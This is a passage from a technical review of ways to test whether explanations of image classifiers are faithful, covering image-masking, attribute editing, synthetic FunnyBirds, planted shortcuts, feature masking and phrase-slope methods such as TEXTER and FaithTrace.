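- **Location.** For concepts with maps, report how often the evidence comes from the part in the concept's name.

A model can classify images much more accurately from its soft concept scores than from the true yes-or-no labels without necessarily leaking information, because a soft score can record how black a wing is, which a yes-or-no label leaves out. To find out whether the extra accuracy comes from the wing or from something else, such as a thistle in the background, researchers have to alter the image.

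## Evidence from altering the image

If an explanation names the real reasons for a label, changing those things in the photograph should change the classifier's scores. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) explains why a model's design can't replace this test. Its classifier's logit is the exact sum of one contribution for each part of a bird, but the paper points out that any linear last layer gives an exact sum. The researchers therefore removed parts from 200 test pictures and compared the parts' ranking by claimed contribution with their ranking by actual effect.

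Two experiments are common for testing explanations in words. In a covering test, researchers hide whatever the explanation mentions and check whether the predicted class changes. In a keep-only test, they hide everything else and check whether the class stays the same. These tests apply comprehensiveness and sufficiency, respectively, to the image.

### White rectangles

Wojciechowski and colleagues ran both tests on their 2024 pipeline. In one, annotators read an explanation and covered the reasons it gave with white rectangles. They could use any number of rectangles but cover at most half of the picture, so if the reasons took up more space than that, they covered the most important ones. In the keep-only test, annotators left only the mentioned parts visible.

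| Source of the text | Covering: class changed | Covering: average fall in probability | Keep-only: class changed | Keep-only: average fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 88% | 0.46 | 66% | 0.26 |
| NLX-GPT | 60% | 0.30 | 84% | 0.40 |
| Captioner | 50% | 0.26 | 80% | 0.38 |

The pipeline did best in both tests, but 66% is a high rate for the keep-only test, where fewer changes are better. In two thirds of the cases, the classifier chose another class even though everything the annotator took the text to mention was still visible. Either the text left out something the classification depended on, or the white surroundings alone changed the prediction.

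The 88% is also less impressive than it looks, because this classifier's predictions change easily. In another test in the paper, strong random noise, which doesn't target any particular reason, changed 81% of the predictions on pictures from ten classes. The probability of the original class fell by only 0.255 on average, so many of those predictions must have been close calls. To interpret the 88%, one would need to know how often randomly placed white rectangles of the same size change the prediction.

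### Did longer explanations lead annotators to cover more?

Annotators probably covered more of the image when working from the pipeline's texts than from those of the other two systems, which Wojciechowski and colleagues mention are much shorter. For the photograph labelled "cradle", the pipeline's text lists five kinds of pattern, and their stated positions together take up two thirds of the picture, more than annotators were allowed to cover. The captioner's text mentions only a guitar case, and if there is none in the picture, the annotator has little to cover.

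A longer text also helps in the keep-only test, because it leaves more of the picture visible. The pipeline's lead in both tests could therefore come partly from its longer texts. The limit of one half reduces this advantage but does not remove it, and readers cannot correct for it because the paper does not report how much area the annotators covered for each system.

The pipeline's texts also name the predicted class. An annotator who reads that the model classified the image as a cradle may cover the cradle regardless of which features the text lists. A text that gives only the label would be a good control. If annotators given only the label changed the predicted class as often as those given the full explanation, the phrases about circular features and rounded edges would have added nothing.

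Wojciechowski and colleagues also ran the pipeline again on the covered pictures. On average, 78% of the neurons in the new record were different. This is only weak evidence that the covered regions had activated the original neurons. LRP ranks neurons for the predicted class, and the predicted class had usually changed, so the record would have changed anyway.

### Unfamiliar pictures

A photograph with large white boxes looks unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so a change in the prediction may be a reaction to the boxes themselves. A white box over a polar bear also leaves a large white shape, which may still count as evidence for a polar bear. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) reports a related criticism that removal tests favour explanation methods that use the same filling internally. For example, a method that finds important regions by painting them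 grey has an advantage in a test that also paints regions grey.

Researchers have several ways to reduce the problem, each with a weakness:

- **Subtracting the score of a blank picture.** *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a test that pastes the important pixels onto a black picture and subtracts the class's score for the black picture alone. This corrects for the classifier's response to black, but not for the artificial edges around the pasted pixels.
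- **Filling the gap with a generated background.** An image generator can replace the white box with something realistic. If it can still see the rest of a goldfinch, however, it may paint the black wings back in.
- **Retraining.** Researchers remove the important parts from all the pictures and train a new model on what is left, so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar.

Ambsdorf describes a version of retraining for explanations in words. Researchers remove the 10%, 20% or 30% of the input that mattered most for the explanation, retrain the model and measure how far the accuracy of its answers falls. They also remove what mattered most for the answer and measure how much less the explanations reveal about the answer. If the explanation and the answer depend on the same evidence, both measures should fall to a similar degree.

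Retraining, though, tests a new model, which may use different evidence from the original. Suppose the original classifier relied mainly on thistles to recognise goldfinches. If someone erased every thistle from the images and retrained it, the new classifier could learn to use the plumage and be just as accurate. The result would wrongly suggest that thistles didn't matter to the original classifier.

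### From phrases to regions

Yamauchi and colleagues used software instead of annotators to test the phrases that TEXTER picks. A model called CLIPSeg scores how well each part of a photograph fits a phrase. The deletion test removes parts step by step, starting with the best-fitting ones, while the insertion test adds them to a blank picture in the same order. Both tests record the classifier's score for the class at each step and take the area under the resulting curve. If a phrase points to important evidence, the score should rise quickly during insertion, giving a large area, and fall quickly during deletion, giving a small one. In the usual form of this test, every method removes the same share of the picture at each step, so a longer explanation gets no advantage.

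| Classifier | Insertion: random phrases | Insertion: Text-To-Concept | Insertion: TEXTER | Deletion: random phrases | Deletion: Text-To-Concept | Deletion: TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.469 | 0.476 | 0.508 | 0.278 | 0.274 | 0.246 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.490 | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.280 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.508 | 0.498 | 0.549 | 0.338 | 0.338 | 0.288 |
| ViT | 0.384 | 0.390 | 0.405 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.270 |
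| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.432 | 0.447 | 0.470 | 0.319 | 0.328 | 0.293 |

TEXTER did best in all ten comparisons, while Text-To-Concept beat random phrases in only five, which is no better than chance. These results are stronger evidence for TEXTER than its CLIP scores because they depend on how the classifier responds to the photograph. But TEXTER's lead over random phrases is small, at 0.008 to 0.042 for insertion and 0.020 to 0.050 for deletion.

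TEXTER's lead may also come just from its phrases pointing to the right object, even if they don't pick out the right property of it. The test again uses PASCAL VOC and the pooled phrase banks, so a random phrase for the label "person" can point to a car. Giving CLIPSeg only the word "person" would show how much "hairstyle" and "facial expression" add to the label.

### Phrases without a region of their own

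When two phrases refer to the same pixels, covering those pixels can't show which phrase describes what the classifier used. Yamauchi and colleagues give the example of "cat body" and "striped pattern". A mask over the cat hides both its shape and its stripes, so the two phrases get about the same score even if the classifier used only the stripes. The same would happen with "snake body" and "scaly texture", or with "yellow plumage" and "round body" for the goldfinch.

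Other phrases have no clear region. TEXTER explained ViT's prediction for a picture of bee-eaters with the phrase "pair bonding behavior". Covering one bird would remove the pair, but it would also remove half of the plumage. The 2024 pipeline's text for the coral reef mentions "similar color patterns" and water covering the entire image, and an annotator who is allowed to cover only half of the picture can't remove either. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes masks can locate and separate the evidence, which can fail for fine details or for evidence spread over the picture.

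These limits matter less when the phrase names a separate object. For a photograph of a goldfish, TEXTER returned "bright orange coloration" for the two ordinary ResNets and "glass aquarium" for DINO ViT-S/8. Someone could hide the aquarium without altering the fish, but covering the fish would not show whether a ResNet used its colour, because that would hide its shape too.

### Editing one attribute

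One can test whether a classifier relies on a colour by changing only that colour. If TEXTER's phrases for the goldfish are right, turning the fish grey should lower the two ResNets' scores for "goldfish" more than DINO ViT-S/8's, while replacing the aquarium with a plain background should lower DINO ViT-S/8's score more than theirs. This would be a demanding test because the explanations predict different results for different classifiers on the same edited pictures.

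Ding and colleagues already apply this idea to sentences by editing the concepts that a vision-language model cites. The main difficulty is changing only one thing. An image generator asked for a goldfinch without black wings may also alter the beak or the light, and any of these changes could affect the score. The image pairs that Meissen and colleagues generated helped with faces but not with tissue slides, so clean edits are probably much easier for some subjects than for others. A reasonable control is to make an edit of similar size to something the sentence doesn't mention, such as the colour of the branch.

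An edit can also replace the evidence for one class with evidence for another. For example, grey plumage makes a bird look less like a goldfinch and may make it look more like a sparrow. This is another reason to record the scores and not just whether the label changes. Suppose an ideal edit sets the "yellow plumage" feature in the goldfinch example to zero and leaves the other five features unchanged. The goldfinch logit drops from 6.1 to 3.1, but the warbler logit drops from 4.07 to 0.87, so the probability of goldfinch rises slightly, from 88% to 90%. A test that counts only class changes would make the plumage look irrelevant, although it contributed the most to the goldfinch logit.

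### Birds built from removable parts

Images are easiest to edit cleanly when the experimenter builds them. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses 50 artificial bird species made from computer-modelled parts. Each species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The software can render the same bird without its beak, so the experimenter does not have to cover the beak with a box. Half of the 50,000 training pictures have random parts removed, so the classifier is also trained on incomplete birds. When the remaining parts fit several species, the training counts all of them as correct.

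The change in the score when a part disappears then estimates how important that part was. The researchers checked 24 combinations of classifier and explanation method against these estimates, using 500 test pictures. They converted each explanation into a list of important parts and, where possible, a score for each part. The table shows five of the combinations. The first column gives the share of pictures on which the classifier kept its prediction when only the listed parts remained, and the second gives the share on which it changed its prediction when the listed parts were removed. The third shows how many of the unimportant parts and background objects the explanation correctly left out. The last gives the average rank correlation between the importance the explanation assigned to the parts and their measured importance, converted from the paper's scale so that 0 means no relation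 and 1 means the same order.

| Explanation method and classifier | Kept the prediction | Changed the prediction | Unimportant items left out | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, VGG16 | 92% | 92% | 97% | 0.34 |
| RISE, ViT | 71% | 70% | 83% | 0.58 |
| A form of LRP, ViT | 92% | 89% | 90% | 0.48 |
| BagNet | 98% | 91% | 91% | 0.52 |
| ProtoPNet | 91% | 92% | 58% | −0.52 |

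RISE finds important regions by hiding random patches. BagNet classifies images by adding up evidence from small patches, and ProtoPNet explains its own classifications by showing similar patches from training pictures.

ProtoPNet's results illustrate the length problem in the 2024 test. It passed the keep-only and removal tests about as often as the better methods, but it also listed 42% of the things that made no difference. An explanation that listed all five parts of every bird would pass both tests perfectly, because keeping all the parts changes nothing and removing them all leaves no bird to recognise. Covering and keep-only tests therefore need a penalty for naming things that don't matter, which the test of the 2024 pipeline lacks.

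Passing both tests also doesn't show that an explanation describes its regions correctly. ProtoPNet explains a classification by pairing patches of the picture with training patches they are meant to resemble. Only 510 of 1,000 such pairs had any body part in common, and 26.3% of the patches in the test pictures contained no part of the bird. A verbal explanation could likewise lead people to cover the right area but misdescribe what the classifier responded to there.

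The correlations in the last column are modest even for the best methods. Hesse and colleagues conclude that current methods tend to find the important areas but can't reliably rank them. This is a reason to distrust the order of the items in a "because" sentence more than the items themselves. The correlations may be modest partly because the estimates come from removing one part at a time. When several parts can each identify a species, removing any one of them has a tiny measured effect, so their order is partly chance. The researchers acknowledge that they treat the parts as if the classifier processed each one separately, which is generally untrue.

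The 24 combinations use heat maps, attention maps, masks and ProtoPNet's matching patches, and none produces sentences. A sentence such as "because it has a curved beak and pink wings" would be easy to add, since it already names the parts. But the existing tests would count "pink wings" as correct even if the classifier had used only the shape of the wings. To check the colour, the experimenter would have to recolour the wings without changing their shape, and the new bird might not match any species the classifier had learned.

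### Planting a shortcut

An experimenter can also know the correct explanation in advance by training the classifier to rely on an irrelevant feature. Suppose the experimenter adds a small orange square to the goldfinch photographs in the training set and to no others. If the trained classifier then labels a sparrow "goldfinch" whenever the picture contains the square, and "sparrow" when it doesn't, the square causes the wrong label, and a faithful explanation has to mention it.

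Security researchers call such a planted trigger a backdoor. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* proposes several tests based on trends, including one that follows a model as it acquires a backdoor and one that uses only part of the trigger. Trends are useful because they check an explanation at more than one point. As the classifier comes to depend on the square, the explanation should list it higher.

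Testing explanations written as sentences requires a second classifier trained without the shortcut, because a captioning system would probably mention a conspicuous orange square on a bird whether or not the classifier used it. Both classifiers should label an ordinary goldfinch with an orange square "goldfinch", but a faithful method should give the square as a reason only for the classifier that learned the shortcut. This test would also detect a phrase bank that contains only sensible reasons, or a language model that omits reasons that don't seem to fit the class.

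A method that works on planted shortcuts and artificial birds may still fail on ordinary photographs. An orange square is simple, local and easy to name, whereas a real shortcut may be as vague as a certain kind of light. Failing these tests is more informative than passing them, because a method that can't name an orange square is unlikely to do better with a subtler cue. Hesse and colleagues recommend using their dataset alongside tests on natural images.

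### Stable wording under noise

Wojciechowski and colleagues also tested how much their explanations changed when they added noise to the pictures. They added a random amount to every pixel value in 500 photographs, 50 from each of ten classes. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.2 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and they clipped any values outside the scale to 0 or 1. They then used BLEU to compare the explanations from before and after adding noise. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words two texts share, from 0 for none to 100 for identical texts.

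| Pictures compared | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Original and 5% noise | 41.33 |
| Original and 20% noise | 30.87 |
| Two different pictures | 26.01 |

Explanations of the same picture resembled each other more than explanations of different pictures, but at 20% noise the difference was only about five points. So small a difference may be appropriate, because 81% of the predictions had changed by then, and a new label needs a new explanation. The score for different pictures is well above zero partly because all the texts share phrases such as "The model classified this image as". GPT-4 can also word the same record differently each time, so some of the change at 5% noise may come from its wording rather than from the classifier. Running GPT-4 twice on the same record would show how much of the change its wording could account for.

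Even a perfect BLEU score would not be evidence of faithfulness, because a program that copies the field guide's description of the predicted species would give the same text for every noisy copy as long as the label stayed the same. Noise can also change a classifier's reasons without changing its label. If the noise hid the black wings and the classifier still chose goldfinch because of the beak, a faithful explanation would have to change. A more useful test would compare changes in the text with changes in the features' contributions, and would count a text as too unstable only if it changed while the contributions stayed nearly the same.

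## Evidence from altering the features

Researchers can also change the features inside the classifier instead of the photograph. To mask a feature, they run the classifier on the picture, overwrite that feature's activation, usually with zero, and let the remaining layers compute new scores. If an explanation names the features that mattered, masking them should change the scores. This method needs no white rectangles, and it can distinguish between features that respond to the same patch of the bird, such as one for its colour and one for its shape.

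### Falling scores and flipped labels

In the goldfinch example, masking gives different answers depending on what the researcher measures:

| Features set to zero | Goldfinch logit | Warbler logit | Goldfinch's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.1 | 4.07 | 2.03 |
| yellow plumage | 3.1 | 0.87 | 2.23 |
| black wings and conical beak | 3.4 | 3.67 | −0.27 |
| branch and blue sky | 6.3 | 3.72 | 2.58 |

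Masking the plumage halves the goldfinch logit but widens its lead over the warbler logit. Masking the wings and beak lowers the goldfinch logit slightly less, yet it changes the predicted label. Reporting both the fall in the logit and any change of label takes no extra work. The sentence tested in the last row lists the two most active features. Masking those features raises both the goldfinch logit and its lead, so neither measure supports the sentence.

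All of these figures can be calculated from the contributions, because the last layer only adds up products. Masking is more informative in earlier layers, where a feature's effect depends on the other features and can't be read from a table of weights.

### Picking neurons after reading a sentence

Wojciechowski and colleagues used masking to test the explanations from their 2024 pipeline. Annotators read an explanation and chose up to five neurons that they thought were most influential. They chose from a list of neurons with descriptions generated by MILAN, the pipeline's naming tool. The researchers then masked the chosen neurons and ran the classifier again.

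| Source of the text | Class changed | Average fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 66% | 0.34 |
| Captioner | 20% | 0.06 |
| NLX-GPT | 19% | 0.07 |

The gap is much wider than in the covering test. The pipeline's effect kept growing as the researchers masked more of the chosen neurons, while nearly all of the effect for the other two systems came from the first neuron. Wojciechowski and colleagues attribute this to classes with one obvious pattern, such as "water" for "sea". An annotator could guess that neuron from the label, so the two weak systems also serve as a rough control for guessing.

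The comparison still favours the pipeline, because its sentences use the same vocabulary as the list. An annotator who reads about "items with circular features" can look for those words on the list, and the neuron they find will probably be one of the ten that LRP ranked highest. The captioner's text about a guitar case is unlikely to match anything on the list. So for the pipeline, the test mostly measures whether LRP finds influential neurons and whether GPT-4 keeps enough of MILAN's wording for a reader to find those neurons on the list. The 66% result is decent evidence that both are true.

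This doesn't show that the names are right. If MILAN had described the neuron for jets of water as "kettles", both the sentence and the list would contain "kettles", and masking the neuron would change the label just as often. A list with descriptions from a different naming tool would be a better test. Annotators could then find the right neurons only if both tools described them in similar terms, and the other two systems would no longer be tested with a list in their competitor's wording. Masking LRP's top five neurons directly, without any text, would also show how much is lost by putting the explanation into words.

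In a third of the cases, masking the neurons that annotators picked did not change the label. Some annotators may have picked the wrong neurons. GPT-4 may also have left out features that didn't seem to fit the class, as it was instructed to, so annotators reading its sentence could not have known to pick them. Or the other neurons may have been enough to keep the label.

### Backup features

A feature can have a backup, meaning another feature that supplies the same evidence when the first is missing. Suppose the plumage feature takes its value from whichever of two earlier features is larger, "yellow" at 2.0 or "lemon-coloured patch" at 1.8. Masking "yellow" lowers the plumage feature from 2.0 to 1.8, which reduces the goldfinch logit by only 0.3. Masking only "lemon-coloured patch" changes nothing, but masking both reduces the logit by 3.0. Someone who masked one feature at a time would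 conclude that "yellow" hardly mattered, although the classifier relied on it heavily.

If altering a feature has a large effect, the output depended on that feature, at least when the replacement value is reasonable. The classifier may also have used features that have little effect when altered. Masking features in groups helps, as does recording the effect as the group grows, which the pipeline's test did. But the number of possible groups doubles with each added feature, so a layer with hundreds of features has too many groups to test them all.

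A backup also makes it harder to decide what the sentence should say. On the photograph itself, "yellow" set the plumage feature's value and the lemon-coloured patch did not, so a sentence that names only "yellow" describes the computation correctly. But it would mislead a developer who wanted to know what to remove to change the label.

### Values the network has never seen

Setting a feature to zero can give it an unnatural value. If the branch feature is close to 3.0 on almost every picture, the later layers have never processed a picture where it is zero, and their output may change more because the input is unusual than because the branch feature is missing. Covering part of a photograph with a white box causes the same kind of problem. This is less of a problem for sparse autoencoder units, since most of them are already zero on most pictures.

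One alternative is to replace the activation with the feature's average. If black wings averages 0.5 across pictures, this lowers the goldfinch logit by 1.2 instead of 1.8. If branch averages 3.0, replacing it changes nothing, which seems right for a feature that is equally active on everything. Another is to copy the value from a different photograph. Each value is realistic by itself, but the combination may be odd, such as a goldfinch's plumage with a gull's beak. None of these replacements is correct in general. The choice depends on whether we want to know what the classifier would have done without the feature, with a typical amount of it, or with the amount in some other picture.

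### A slope for every phrase

Masking requires named features, and systems that choose from a phrase bank don't have them. FaithTrace, which Yamauchi and colleagues released in May 2026, gives each phrase a direction in the space of the classifier's features instead. It then measures how steeply the class's logit rises in that direction. The derivation has four steps:

1. Translate the picture's feature vector *f* into CLIP's space with the usual affine function, *u* = *A f* + *b*. If *t* is the phrase's CLIP vector, scaled to length 1, the similarity between phrase and picture is *s* = (*u* · *t*) / ‖*u*‖.
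2. Work out which change in *u* would raise *s* fastest. The quotient rule gives (*t* − *s û*) / ‖*u*‖, where *û* is *u* scaled to length 1.
3. Carry this back to the classifier's features. Since *u* depends on *f* through the table *A*, the chain rule gives the direction *v* = *A*ᵀ(*t* − *s û*) / ‖*u*‖, where *A*ᵀ is *A* with its rows and columns exchanged.
4. Scale *v* to length 1, call the result *v̂*, and take a small step of size ε along it. The logit changes by approximately ε × (gradient of the logit · *v̂*).

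The product in the last bracket is the phrase's score. FaithTrace computes this score for 130 phrases from a bank built like TEXTER's and returns the highest-scoring one. When the last layer is linear, the gradient is the class's weights, so the score is *w*(*c*) · *v̂*.

Unlike hiding regions of the photograph, altering the features can give different scores to "snake body" and "scaly texture", which cover the same pixels but have different directions. To check that the directions mean what the phrases say, Yamauchi and colleagues took a large step along some of them and synthesised pictures from the resulting features. The picture for "vibrant blue plumage" showed more blue and more feather-like structure, and the one for "perched on rock" showed rocky textures. These results are encouraging but cover only a few phrases.

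### Judging a method by its own score

Yamauchi and colleagues compared the slopes of phrases from three methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. These are the results for ResNet-18:

| Method | Average slope, top phrase | Negative slopes, top phrase | Average slope, top five | Negative slopes, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithTrace | 0.161 | 3.7% | 0.114 | 8.7% |
| TEXTER | 0.062 | 30.9% | 0.034 | 38.8% |
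| Text-To-Concept | 0.024 | 43.8% | 0.006 | 50.0% |

FaithTrace picks the phrase with the highest slope, and the table ranks methods by slope, so no other way of choosing from the same bank could beat it. Its lead is therefore a result of the design and not evidence that its phrases are more faithful. The drop from 0.161 to 0.114 also follows from the design, because the average of the five best scores can't exceed the best one. For 37 photographs (3.7%), even the best phrase had a negative slope, which means every phrase in the bank did. The paper attributes this to gaps in the bank.

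Phrases picked at random from the bank had an average slope of −0.088, and 83% of them were negative, which is odd because language models wrote the bank to describe the predicted class. This may be partly because the direction leads away from the picture's current features, which already give the class a high logit. CLIP's separate regions for pictures and texts may also contribute, because every phrase then moves the features towards the text region. Either way, a negative slope doesn't show that the thing described counts against the class. Subtracting the slope of a neutral phrase such as "a photo" would give a more meaningful zero.

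The paper's other measure, the influence curve, takes larger steps. It moves the features by 1% to 32% of their length towards the phrase (insertion) and away from it (deletion). At each of six steps, it records the change in a confidence score between 0 and 1, based on the class's lead over its closest rival. For ResNet-18, FaithTrace's top three phrases raised confidence by a total of 0.087 on insertion and lowered it by a total of 0.193 on deletion, compared with 0.016 and 0.093 for TEXTER's. Comparing the class with its rival makes this a somewhat harder test, but it isn't independent of how FaithTrace selects phrases. In a linear last layer, the logit changes by exactly the step size times the slope, so FaithTrace's phrases still have an advantage.

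Deleting random phrases lowered confidence by 0.046, even though most of them had negative slopes and moving away from them should have raised the class's logit. A likely reason is that a long step in almost any direction narrows the class's lead over some other class. The longest steps can also produce impossible features. In the goldfinch example, a step of 32% of the vector's length, or about 1.57, away from "conical beak" would take the beak feature from 1.0 to about −0.5, which cannot occur in a layer that sets negative numbers to zero. Deletion results therefore mean little unless they are compared with results for random phrases.

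### More of something that isn't there

A slope measures what would happen if the picture had more of something, not how much it already had. The derivation shows this because *t* − *s û* is the part of the phrase's vector perpendicular to the picture's vector.

The goldfinch table can illustrate the difference. Suppose the translation leaves the features unchanged and each phrase points along one feature. Suppose also that the table has a seventh feature, "white wing bars", with a weight of 1.4 for goldfinch. Its activation is zero because the wing bars are hidden in this photograph.

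| Phrase | Activation | Weight for goldfinch | Contribution | FaithTrace slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| white wing bars | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.40 |
| yellow plumage | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| black wings | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| conical beak | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| thistle | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| branch | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.84 |
| blue sky | 2.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.97 |

Ranking the six features in the photograph by slope gives the same order as ranking them by contribution, which counts in the method's favour. But the top phrase describes something that contributed nothing. If the photograph had shown no yellow plumage, the slope for "yellow plumage" would have been 1.5, higher than on the picture where plumage supplied half of the logit. The slope for "branch" is strongly negative, although its contribution is positive.

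Real phrase banks give some protection, but only for the minority of phrases written by a model that was given the photograph. A simple safeguard would be to remove the phrase's direction from the features and check that the logit falls, much as Canizales and colleagues erase concepts. Removing the plumage would lower the logit by 3.0, while removing the absent wing bars would not change it.

For all five classifiers, the average slope for FaithTrace's top three phrases was higher on misclassified photographs than on the general sample. ResNet-18's was 0.190 on 100 misclassified photographs and 0.132 on the general sample. Yamauchi and colleagues treat the results on errors as further support for the method, but the slopes could also be higher because a picture with little of the predicted class in it has more room for improvement.

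In Yamauchi and colleagues' main example, a classifier labelled a jay "little blue heron". Text-To-Concept returned "bird in motion" and TEXTER returned "foraging behavior", both of which could describe almost any bird. FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat". Most training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, so the researchers infer that the background misled the classifier.

They may well be right, and a developer can at least test the "wetland habitat" hypothesis. But if the classifier has learned to associate herons with wetlands, adding more wetland would raise the heron logit on nearly any photograph, including one of a jay on a lawn. The slope supports the claim that the classifier has this bias. Showing that the bias caused this error would require replacing the jay's background, or masking the features that respond to it, and checking whether the heron label goes away.

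### When TEXTER wins one test and loses another

The two papers from the same team reach conflicting conclusions about TEXTER for the transformer DINO ViT-S/8. In the table, the region test uses PASCAL VOC and the other tests use ImageNet.

| Test | Random phrases | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity to TEXTER's synthesised pictures (higher is better) | 0.226 | 0.224 | 0.234 |
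| Classifier's score when the phrase's regions are hidden (lower is better) | 0.319 | 0.328 | 0.293 |
| Average slope, top phrase (higher is better) | −0.027 | 0.003 | −0.008 |
| Negative slopes, top phrase (lower is better) | 78.7% | 48.7% | 62.5% |

TEXTER does best on Yamauchi and colleagues' original tests, but 62.5% of its top phrases have a negative slope, which is worse than Text-To-Concept's result. On the influence curves for the same classifier, TEXTER's phrases do about as well as random ones.

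The earlier tests have the weaknesses already described, but the later test is not enough to discredit them, because its slope penalises things that are already prominent in the picture, as good reasons often are. All of these tests also rely on CLIP to connect words with features or regions, so they could share its errors. A fairer test would be to plant a shortcut, such as the orange square, and see which method ranks it first when the square is present and leaves it out when the square is absent.

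### Swapping internal states during training

While the methods above alter features to choose or test an explanation, *CAuSE* alters them to train the system that writes it. It explains classifiers that take a picture and a text together, for example to decide whether a meme is offensive. GPT-2 receives the classifier's internal state and writes an explanation. A copy of the classifier's final layers then has to recover the prediction from GPT-2's output.

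Training the copy to give the same answers would not ensure that it works in the same way. The researchers therefore swap internal states between inputs:

1. They run one input and record the activations of a random 20% of the neurons in the final layers.
2. They run a second input but overwrite those neurons with the recorded values.
3. They make the corresponding swap in the copy and adjust the explaining system until both give similar class probabilities.

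The swapped values come from real inputs, so each one is realistic, which avoids part of the problem with setting features to zero. GPT-2 learns its wording from explanations written by people or, for the memes, by GPT-4o.

To test whether the explanations are faithful, the researchers alter the classifier's internal state until its prediction changes, feed the altered state to the explaining system, and check whether the class predicted by that system changes too. Some altered states are so unusual that the explaining system produces no usable class. The main score therefore combines the agreement on usable outputs with the share of outputs that are usable. Full training gave the best combined score in 10 of the 12 pairings of four classifiers with three datasets, with values from 25 to 81 out of 100.

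For one meme classifier, the combined score rose from 18 with text training alone to 53 with the full method. The system had mainly become better at giving a usable answer when the internal state was unusual. The share of usable outputs rose from 10% to 50%, while agreement on those outputs fell from 83% to 55%.

More importantly, the score depends only on the class in the explanation, not on the reason given. For the question "Is a storm going on?", one classifier answered "yes", and the explanation was "yes because it is black and white". *CAuSE* presents this as a faithful explanation that reveals a shortcut. That would be a useful discovery if true, but "yes because of the dark clouds" would get the same score. Testing the classifier on the same photograph in colour would check the reason directly.

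The paper also gives a proof that the explaining system mirrors the classifier's causal structure. The proof covers the whole chain, including the copy, which receives GPT-2's numerical scores for all possible words instead of the sentence itself. Those scores can contain information that is missing from the sentence. When the system is in use, the copy is removed and the reader gets only the sentence. Training also includes example reasons only for inputs that the classifier got right. For wrong predictions, the system learns only to reproduce the label, although explanations are most useful for errors.

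### Giving the directions names before finding them

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, bring names and masking together without changing the classifier. Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition, starts with 25 short phrases that a language model writes for each class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. CLIP scores how well each phrase fits each position in the training pictures, using the red-circle technique that Benou and Riklin Raviv also used. The method then looks for one direction *d*(*k*) per phrase, with no negative entries, so that at every position

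feature vector ≈ Σ *S*(*k*) × *d*(*k*), summed over the 25 phrases *k*,

where *S*(*k*) is CLIP's score for phrase *k* at that position. The scores stay fixed and only the directions are learned. For a new picture, the method keeps the directions and calculates how much of each is needed to rebuild the features. Researchers can then add or remove one named direction at a time and run the last layer on the result.

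Akash and colleagues measured how well the prediction recovers as the top concepts are added and how much it degrades as they are removed. Higher scores are better on both measures. The table shows results for a ResNet-34 classifier on 500 ImageNet classes. The other three methods also find directions but do not name them.

| Method | Adding concepts | Removing concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Language-Anchored Decomposition | 0.973 | 0.902 |
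| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |

The named directions perform well, though FACE does better on removal, probably because it tunes its directions to reproduce the classifier's output and may use any direction that helps, whether or not it has a name. On photographs of the retina, however, the named directions score higher, at 0.954 against 0.863 for FACE. Adding phrases raises the removal score on ImageNet from 0.860 with 10 phrases per class to 0.953 with 50, but these scores describe a whole set of concepts, not the two or three that fit in a sentence.

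The percentages that the method prints beside its phrases give each phrase's share of the rebuilt features, not its share of the logit. In the goldfinch example, this kind of percentage would rank "branch" first because it has the highest activation. To support a "because" sentence, the calculation would have to include the weights of the last layer.

Akash and colleagues argue that the language matters, because the removal score fell from 0.902 to 0.507 when they let the method learn the scores *S* instead of taking them from CLIP. This shows that CLIP's maps help to find influential directions, but not that the phrases are the right names for them. FACE reaches 0.939 without any language, so a high removal score doesn't depend on having names. A stricter control would run the method on pictures of cats with phrases written for guitars. If "maple neck" and "tuning pegs" produced equally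 influential directions, the masking results would be no evidence that the phrases describe the directions correctly.
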